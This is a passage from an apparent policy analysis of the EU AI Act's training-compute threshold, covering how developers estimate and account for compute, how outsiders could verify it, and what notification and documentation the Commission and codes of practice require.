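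Raising the threshold would reduce the AI Office's workload only temporarily. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, after which the largest models would be as far above the new threshold as they had been above the old one. The median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, so raising the threshold tenfold to that level would only halve the number of models to supervise.

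A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker suggests tying it to a percentile of the models released each year, and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Both ideas make verification more important, because one company's duties would depend partly on the compute another company reported. Under a fixed threshold, a company can hide a model by reporting a false figure, but if the threshold depends on the largest run, a leading company could raise it for everybody by exaggerating its compute. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might time their disclosures to do this.

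### Measures an outsider could check more easily

| Measure | When it is known | What an outsider could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud bills and chip counts, but not utilisation |
| Training cost | Before training, as a budget | Invoices and accounts, once the rule defines which costs count |
| Benchmark scores | After training | The outsider's own tests |
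| Number of users | After release | The provider's customer records |
| Company revenue or research spending | At the end of the financial year | Audited accounts and tax filings |

Training cost is nearly the same measure as training compute, in a different unit. Auditors are more familiar with cost, but a rule would have to define whether salaries and failed experiments count, and the spending limit would need regular adjustment for the price of computing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a given sum buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, a fixed spending limit would allow a run almost two and a half times as large after three years.

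Benchmark scores measure capability more directly than compute does, but Heim and Koessler consider them much harder to verify, since a tester needs expertise and sometimes confidential details of the model. That seems too pessimistic for a model already on sale, because anyone can buy access and run a test, while only the developer can say what hardware utilisation it achieved in training.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the developer may have lowered them deliberately or the tester may have asked the questions poorly. A company that wants to avoid regulation has no reason to fake a high score, so tests are most useful for finding capable models that a compute threshold has missed.

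Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms and would deal with much of the efficiency problem. But researchers have not agreed how to measure it, and an outsider might need more of the developer's confidential information to calculate it than to count ordinary compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

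The number of users indicates how many people a faulty or misused model could affect. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there, and market impact is one of the criteria the Commission considers for designation. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute to find the most widely used models. Outsiders again depend on the provider for this number, because the provider holds the customer records. If a company releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, even the company may not know how many people use the model.

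### Regulating companies instead of models

A rule based on a company's revenue or research spending would regulate the developer as a whole. For example, any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research in a year would have safety and reporting duties for all its advanced work.

The main argument for this is that the model is becoming a poor unit to regulate. Erben and colleagues describe developers that constantly update their models, merge them and train them on the output of other models. A rule about models has to specify which version is new and which computation belongs to it. A rule about companies could avoid much of this difficulty. It could also cover models whose abilities come from good data or long reasoning, and models that the company uses only internally. Companies also tend to organise security and staff training for all their models together. The spending test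 would be easier to check, and it would probably identify most developers of the most advanced models, since these are a small number of wealthy organisations.

It would be more likely to miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and efficiency gains make such companies more likely. Revenue is an especially late signal, because a start-up can train a model long before earning anything from it. A revenue test alone would also cover a large bank or supermarket chain that does no advanced AI research. That is one reason to combine it with a compute threshold, as California and New York do, but the combined test still depends on setting that threshold correctly.

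Research spending is a closer match, but a company's accounts don't have to separate AI research from other research. Someone would have to decide how to divide the cost of chips used for both experiments and serving customers. A company could also move the work to a subsidiary or contractor, so the law would need to count the spending of related firms.

An authority supervising a company would still need to know which models the company was training and which to examine first. Compute records would help, but the company could leave a training run out of them.

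## How a developer calculates its training compute

The European Commission lets a developer calculate its training compute from either the hardware it used or the model's size and training data. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximate, because chip settings and the software that translates a program for the chip affect how many operations the hardware performs. The developer also has to decide which of its computing counts toward the model, and near a threshold this decision can affect whether the total crosses it as much as the calculation does.

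### Chips and hours

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the same four numbers as the sum in the invented case:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The developer takes the number of chips and the training time from its own records. If the number of chips changed during training, it calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format, so the developer has to use the figure for the format it trained in. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one.

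The utilisation has to be a percentage of the same peak speed that the developer uses in the calculation. If a chip performing 400 trillion operations a second is at 40% of its 16-bit peak and 20% of its 8-bit peak, a developer that multiplies the 8-bit peak by 40% doubles its estimate. If the developer has to guess its utilisation, the estimate can vary threefold, as in the invented case.

This method counts all the computation that ran on the chips, however unusual the training technique, but it can't split the total by technique. When two programs share a chip, the developer can't measure how much of the chip each one used. Erben and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques from the count, but the Commission's guidelines exclude several.

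### Parameters and tokens

The parameter-based estimate starts with the number of operations needed to process one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token.

In the backward pass, the software works out how to correct the model. It does two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One traces the error back through the model's layers, and the other finds how much each parameter contributed to it. Together they take about 4N operations, which brings the total to 6N per token:

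training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any given token, which in a dense model means all of them. Training tokens are all the tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the number of training tokens is 10 trillion. Using the dataset size instead would make the compute figure 164 times too low.

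When part of a model is frozen and the rest is trained, Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. This matters when models write their own training data.

### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model for outsiders to try both methods. The company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

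6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The simple formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Meta trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% of the training used texts of about 131,000. Including the attention computation, Erben and colleagues give a total of 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result is about 6% too low.

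The difference comes from attention, which adds roughly 6 × layers × width × text length operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Meta's paper gives Llama 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a text length of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 10^11 operations per token, or 4% on top of the simple formula. At 131,072 tokens, it adds 67%. With 5% of the training at the longer length, the average is about 7%, which gives almost exactly the detailed figure.

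The Commission allows the simple formula for large dense models. It regards a model as large if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Even with inputs of 131,072 tokens, Llama has tens of millions of times more parameters than that threshold, yet the formula misses two-fifths of the computation at that length. A developer that trained mostly on long texts could therefore pass the test and still underestimate its training compute.

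Detailed counts can also differ. In its instructions for benchmarking this model, NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the simple formula gives. At that rate, the whole run would take about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, even without any long texts. Much of the excess would disappear if NVIDIA left out comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use.

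For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card (a technical summary released with the model) gives 30.84 million H100 hours. The paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. At 41%, the sum is:

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The range of utilisation gives a total of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle figure is about 19% above the simple estimate and 11% above the detailed one. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reports for most of the work at full scale, the run should have taken 26 to 28 million chip-hours, but the model card reports a few million more. Stoppages may account for some of them, although Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the frequent chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Post-training may account for others, but Meta does not break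 the hours down.

All these estimates are well above 10^25, so the disagreement has no legal effect for this model. The two methods are not fully independent, because the utilisation figure normally includes the parameter-based count. To calculate utilisation, a developer normally multiplies the operations the model needs per token by the tokens processed per second, then divides by the chips' combined peak speed. Multiplying the result by the same peak speed and the same time gives the parameter-based estimate again.

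The gap between the two estimates for Llama therefore comes mostly from Meta's figure for chip hours, not from a second measurement of the operations. A mistake about the number of active parameters would affect both estimates. A fully independent estimate would require measuring how hard the chips worked without relying on the developer's description of the model.

### When the two estimates disagree

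Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier research in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, but the spread in their own sample suggests that some pairs differed by more.

For one of the Commission's examples, the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates appear to be much further apart. The Commission estimates that a model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100 hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. For the parameter-based formula to give the same result, the developer would have needed about 100 trillion training tokens, and no other model on the Commission's list used more than 36 trillion. Either the utilisation was much lower than 50%, or the hours included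 other work, such as running a larger model to help train this one.

A difference of this kind can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25. Meta's model card lists 7 million H100 hours for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and more than 15 trillion training tokens. The parameter-based estimate is about 6.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The hardware-based estimate is between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 if this model had the same utilisation as the larger one. The card does not give the smaller model's utilisation, so the hardware-based estimate is uncertain, but a developer with these two estimates could defend placing the model either above or below the threshold.

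Erben and colleagues would have regulators compare the two estimates, and would also average them to settle the model's status. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) in their main text, but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller figure, in their annex. The choice can change a model's classification. If the estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, below it.

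The error can be far larger for sparse models. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times as much and above the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models.

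Compute is even harder to calculate for models with very short number formats. Some experimental designs store each parameter as a single bit, so that additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the reported compute by a factor of about 38. They base this figure on the energy the chips would save, not on a count of operations, and it conflicts with their own advice to count every operation equally, whatever its format. The Commission also requires developers to count operations this way.

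### What belongs in the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count the cumulative compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A recital of the AI Act gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. If the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, its training compute includes only the compute that directly contributed to changing its parameters. A developer may therefore have to calculate the cumulative total to find out whether this narrower definition applies.

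Erben and colleagues would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state. They would leave out anything a developer could reuse to train other models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a stricter rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which would count all the compute the developer used to reach the finished product. They argue that narrower rules encourage developers to move work into whatever those rules leave out.

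| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Doesn't count if reusable | Counts |
| Writing attempts in reinforcement learning | Not named, but probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Merging several models | All their training counts | Shared training counts once, then each model's own | Counts |
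| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Don't count | Don't count | Count |
| Training only to make the model safer | Counts | Counts | Exempt, with a justification |

If a developer has a model write 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have found the ten without the rest. But the Commission excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates ten batches of data and keeps one could therefore count the other nine as part of the selection or exclude them as failed experiments.

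The total also excludes compute used to generate synthetic data if that data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. The annex to the guidelines has no exception for data that the developer published itself. Casper and colleagues foresaw this kind of problem with free resources in general, and suggest that regulators still count resources that a developer released itself shortly before starting on the model, for example in the previous six months.

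Erben and colleagues prefer to exclude reusable synthetic data altogether, though they acknowledge that the recital names it. This is partly because an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They also want to treat a company that generates its data the same as one that buys it. Under the Commission's rule, a company that buys private data written by someone else's model has to estimate the compute used to generate it, and may not know how large that model is. Generating a trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP if the model has 50 billion active parameters and 10^24 FLOP if it has 500 billion.

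The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, although the method accounts for a growing share of training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The compute used for these adjustments clearly counts. Generating the attempts probably counts too, because they resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores attempts, but does not say whether running it counts.

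The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the games would be more than 500 times too low. They would include the games because the moves depended on how well the system played at the time and would be of little use for training a different system.

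**Distillation.** In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train the teacher, but the final version excludes it. They call this the "distillation loophole" and point to DeepSeek-V3, which its developer made partly by distilling R1. The widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

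Meta used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the two smaller ones during post-training. Under the final guidelines, none of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to pre-train the large model counts towards the 70-billion-parameter version. Counting all of it would also be odd, because the same compute would count towards every student model's total, however little the student learned from the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to run the teacher, and only when its outputs are specific to the student, but they admit that distillation needs more thought.

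**Merging and discarded versions.** Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 8 × 10^23 FLOP on each of three specialised versions. If the developer releases the best version and discards the others, the total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it averages the parameters of all three, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the merged model is hardly any better. The Commission's rules and those of Erben and colleagues give the same totals.

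When a developer combines several separately trained models into a mixture-of-experts model, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the parameters that go into it, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to train the largest component. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's approach and 10^25 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' approach. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

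To save memory, developers sometimes delete intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations performed from six per parameter to eight. The Commission excludes the repeated operations, so a developer that measures what its chips did may have to subtract up to a quarter of the total before reporting it. Casper and colleagues would include them.

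**Safety work.** The Commission excludes compute used for tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and simulated attacks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still counts, because it changes the parameters. To avoid discouraging such training, Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer can show that it only reduces risk. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable. Their argument seems better near a threshold, where a developer would have a strong reason to describe ordinary training as safety work.

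### A model on the line

The 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the invented case would fit a model with 100 billion active parameters pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer could use another 10^24 FLOP for other work, about 11% of the pre-training total, before reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another 1%, roughly what Erben and colleagues estimate for the fine-tuning of Llama 3's largest model, would leave the total well below the threshold, but another 12% would put it over.

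Suppose the model writes 3 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and 0.9 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. The developer selects 0.5 trillion of these tokens and trains the model on them.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.00 × 10^24 |
| Writing attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 0.60 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 0.9 × 10^12 | 0.18 × 10^24 |
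| Training on the selected text | 6 × 10^11 × 0.5 × 10^12 | 0.30 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.08 × 10^24 |

The total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. But this is only 0.8% above the threshold, so a small reduction would bring the total below it.

| Accounting choice | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Count every step | 1.008 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Treat half the synthetic data as failed experiments | 9.99 × 10^24 | No |
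| Publish the synthetic data | 9.90 × 10^24 | No |
| Count only the training steps, not the writing | 9.30 × 10^24 | No |
| Add 7% to pre-training for long texts | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Add a discarded run of 5 × 10^23 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

Publishing the data fits the Commission's rule as written. Leaving out the compute used for the writing is much harder to defend because the recital names synthetic data generation, although a developer could point out that the guidelines never mention reinforcement learning. Adding the discarded run follows Casper and colleagues and goes beyond what the Commission asks.

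Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track small items in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. The extra work in this example makes up 11%. If the developer left it out, it would report 9 × 10^24 for a model that is above the threshold under the Commission's rules. Erben and colleagues consider the allowance reasonable because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. It would make no difference for most models, but it determines whether a model this close to the threshold is reported as above it.

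### Telling a false figure from a cautious one

Every total in the last table is also within the error the Commission allows. A provider may use any method as long as the estimate is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25 within this margin. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex gives no rule for cases where the margin extends past the threshold.

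Some allowance is unavoidable because a provider may have to estimate the total before training has finished, but it makes a dishonest figure hard to identify. Two developers could do exactly the work in the example and both report 9.99 × 10^24. One might have kept notes on its synthetic data and regarded half the batches as failed experiments from the start. The other might have calculated 1.008 × 10^25, seen that it would have to notify, and relabelled those batches as failed experiments. Their reports could be identical, and an official who repeated the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with either.

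To show that the second report was false, the Commission would need evidence of what the developer believed when it made the estimate, such as an earlier calculation or a message about why the label had changed. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised account that describes each activity, shows the calculation, and justifies every estimate and exemption. An official could then question the decision about the failed batches instead of arguing about a single total. The second developer could still invent a reason for that decision, but it would have to put the reason in writing.

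The difficulty is greatest close to the threshold. If a dense model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, no choice about how to count synthetic data or failed batches would bring the total down to 9 × 10^24. To report that total, the developer would have to misstate the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, and someone could in principle prove those figures wrong.

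## Notifying the regulator and documenting the model

A developer may have to produce several documents besides the notice to the European Commission and the technical documentation, some public and some confidential. Some of them would be much more useful to an outsider than others.

### The notice to the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act sets the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission and requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold.

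The European Commission asks for little detail in that information: the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The same guidelines accept an estimate that is off by 30%, so the second significant figure means little.

Erben and colleagues recommended a longer list, so that officials could check the estimate for themselves:

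- the number and type of chips for each phase of training, and possibly the network if the run is spread over several sites
- the expected utilisation, based on small trial runs, and the number format
- the method of calculation and its assumptions, such as the model's design, the size of the dataset and the expected rate of chip failures
- the shortest and longest time that training might take
- a timetable with an expected end date

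They give two sections of Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example, although the paper has no training timetable and doesn't fully describe the data. An official with the longer list could redo the calculation and could ask, months later, why a run planned for 60 days had taken 90. An official with only the Commission's two items could judge whether the method was sensible but would depend on the provider to include the inputs.

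A notice is fairly good evidence that a large run is happening, since a company has little to gain by inventing one. A company that gives notice also has less reason to understate its compute than one reporting a figure just below the threshold, because the duties are the same at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as at 5 × 10^25. The exception is a provider that wants to contest its classification, because the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

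Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list doesn't have to include compute figures, but readers could compare it with outside estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's, and ask about any missing models.

### When a developer knows it will cross

The two-week deadline depends on when a developer knows its model will cross the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues distinguish six stages at which it might know this, and warn that their timing varies considerably between companies.

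| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | An approximate parameter count and the most compute it could use |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | The architecture, the amount of data and a preliminary plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from small trial runs, and a better compute estimate |
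| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | A final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Measurements of actual utilisation |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final total |

They would start the notification period when the developer commits resources. By then the estimate is reliable, and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. The Commission settled on roughly the same moment by calling for an estimate before the main pre-training run. It expects a notice if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. It relies on a recital of the Act, according to which training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance.

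Even so, officials may hear about a run only after it has begun. A developer that commits its chips three days before training could send its notice on the eleventh day of the run and still meet the two-week deadline, although the Act also requires notice "without delay".

Proving that a notice was late would be harder. On these timings, the first and last stages are five to eighteen months apart, and a company accused of waiting too long could reply that its earlier estimates were too uncertain to count as knowledge. The Commission would then have to establish what the company's staff believed on a particular date, mostly from budgets, trial results and messages that the company holds. A cloud contract has a date that the company can't easily change, but reserving enough chips for 10^25 FLOP doesn't show that the developer meant to use them all on one model. Erben and colleagues asked for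 a clear standard of "reasonable certainty", and the Commission uses the phrase "reasonably likely" without giving a probability.

For a very large run, it is easier to establish when the developer knew it would cross the threshold. If a developer plans to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP and its first estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, even the low end, about 1.3 × 10^25, is above the threshold, so the developer can hardly claim it didn't know.

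The invented case, in which the developer added 2 × 10^24 FLOP at a second cloud company, is much less clear. The deadline for notifying the regulator depends on when the developer decided to do the extra training, and the computing records would be identical whenever that was. If the developer again had 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the extra training would take about six days and the model would cross the threshold on the third day. If the developer had planned the extra training from the beginning, it should have notified the regulator around the start of the first run. If it decided only on the morning the extra training began, it would have two weeks from then to notify, and it could finish training and have the model on sale eight days before the deadline.

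**Continuous training.** All six stages rely on a training run having a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues think developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a pre-trained model and the compute accumulates gradually.

Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 1.5 × 10^23 every month. It will cross the threshold in the fourteenth month. A developer with a two-year plan knows this from the start, but one that approves each month's update separately can say it didn't know until the fourteenth. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to avoid writing long-term plans.

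Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should begin when a provider commits to a training programme that it projects will exceed the threshold within a defined period, but they don't say how long that period should be. If it were twelve months, the developer in this example would have to notify in the second month, and an official could check the projection by extending the previous months' totals. The guidelines have no such period, though the duty to keep tracking compute should at least mean that a provider notices when it crosses the threshold.

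### Contesting the classification

A provider that contests its model's classification must submit its arguments with the notice, often before the model exists, so the test scores it cites may be forecasts, for example extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the data processing, and the tools and input length it expects the model to handle. A provider that contests classification may therefore tell the Commission far more about its model than one that doesn't.

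The arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, the provider of a modest model just above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to escape the stricter duties later.

Erben and colleagues expect providers to struggle to make this case before training, though they could compare their design with existing models. A forecast is useful as evidence because it can be checked against the finished model. If a provider forecast a score of 60% and the finished model scored 85% on the same test, the Commission would have grounds to reopen the decision, though the error might be an honest one. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to use forecasts more widely, by requiring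 providers to predict test results before full training and placing further requirements on those that predict badly.

### The technical documentation

Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. The items Erben and colleagues quote from it include the computational resources used for training, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the "known or estimated energy consumption". The documentation must also cover the data used for training and testing.

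The annex is brief, but most companies have a more detailed version to work from, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). The voluntary code also has chapters on copyright and on safety and security. A provider can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the chapter says that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

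When the duties began in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign any part of the Code. Both still have to keep the documentation the Act requires.

The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which sets a different level of detail for each reader. Signatories can use another format if it contains the same information.

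| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range, such as 100–500 billion |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
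| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The provider must give the last column to companies that want to build on its model, without waiting for a request. It keeps the other two columns on file until the AI Office requests information from them, either for itself or for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are strictly necessary. Signatories must also publish a contact address, and the chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation.

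### What an official could do with the form

The AI Office's column gives an official nearly all the information needed to estimate training compute by either of the two standard methods, but each method requires some information that the column doesn't include.

The hardware-based estimate needs the utilisation, for which the form has no field. It might appear in the description of how the provider measured its compute. The form also allows the provider to round chip-days to one significant figure. In the invented case, 10,000 chips for 26 days make 260,000 chip-days, which the developer could enter as 3 × 10^5. At 40% utilisation, an official would calculate:

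3 × 10^5 days × 86,400 s × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold, while the declared figure of 9 × 10^24 is below it. The official couldn't conclude anything from the difference, because the same rounded entry would cover any value from 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.21 × 10^25.

The parameter-based estimate needs the number of active parameters, but the form gives the total. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large, using the total would make the estimate far too high. The active count can instead be estimated from another figure on the form, since providers have to report how much computation the finished model uses for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a report of 2 × 10^16 FLOP for that task implies about 100 billion active parameters.

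The form also leaves out some details that affect the compute total, which matter when the total is near a threshold. It recommends 20 words on the architecture and 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data, including any models that generated it. It has a box to tick for private synthetic data, but it doesn't require the provider to report how many generated tokens were discarded.

A metered energy figure could provide an independent check on reported compute, because someone else may own the meter. But if a provider doesn't know how much energy it used, the *Model Documentation Form* lets it estimate the amount from its computational resources. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the same option. An energy figure calculated from the compute figure will agree with it even if the compute figure is wrong.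 If the cloud company hasn't supplied enough information for an estimate, the provider may enter "N/A" and say what is missing. The provider must describe its method, so an official can at least tell whether the energy was metered or calculated.

The provider of a downloadable model can enter a hash of the file on the form as evidence of which model the documentation covers. For an online service, the provider can enter the address customers use. That address stays the same when the provider replaces the model behind it, so it doesn't tie the documentation to a particular version.

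Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after release. They must also protect the information from "unintended alterations", though the chapter does not require a digital signature or a copy held by a third party. If a provider keeps every version intact, an official could see that a compute estimate had fallen from 1.01 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 from one version to the next and ask why.

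Two providers can also use different methods to fill in the same field. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods through a delegated act, to make documentation "comparable and verifiable". Where no such act exists, each provider describes its own method on the form.

### What other companies receive

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model needs to know what it is working with. Annex XII lists the minimum:

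- the tasks the model is meant for, and the rules on acceptable use
- its release date, its licence and how the provider distributes it
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the types, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the types and sources of its training data, and how the provider processed them

The annex lists "number of parameters", but a signatory can give a range on the form as wide as 100 to 500 billion. Even with an exact number, a customer could not estimate the training compute without knowing the amount of training data.

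Customers can discover other kinds of error, such as a maximum input shorter than the documentation says, because their products will soon fail on long documents. They can also ask the provider for more information if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act, and under the transparency chapter the provider normally has 14 days to answer. Customers have a reason to test what the model does and the means to do it, but no reason or means to check how much compute the provider used to train it.

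### The public summary of training content

The only document about training that every provider must publish is a summary of the content it used. Article 53 requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. The template covers public datasets, private datasets, pages collected from the web, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, a provider lists the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. The summary gives the amount of data only in broad ranges.

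A newspaper could compare the list with its own server records, which show visits from the provider's web crawler (a program that copies pages). If the crawler had copied the newspaper's whole archive but the newspaper wasn't on the list, it would have reason to question the provider. The omission wouldn't prove an error, because the provider might have collected the pages without using them, or the newspaper might fall outside the top 10%. The owner of a private dataset is better able to check the list if it has a contract showing what it sold.

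Readers can infer very little about compute from the summary. The data ranges are too broad for the parameter-based estimate, and a list of sources doesn't show how many times the model processed each one. A missing summary isn't necessarily a breach, because older models have a later deadline.

The summary matters more for open-source models, because it can be the only document on training that the provider has to produce. According to the European Commission, these providers are also exempt from giving information to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must not charge for the model and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. An outsider can get the parameter count from those files, but the parameter-based estimate also requires the number of training tokens,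 which the provider may never state precisely.

### The safety framework and the model report

Notification also triggers a separate series of risk documents. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory must approve a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework describes how the signatory will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as risks increase. The signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

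Before release, the company also writes a model report that applies the framework to one model. It has to contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, and its training method and data
- a detailed justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests, with how the company ran and scored them
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each of those tests
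- any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers
- the techniques the company expects to use to develop the model further over the next six months

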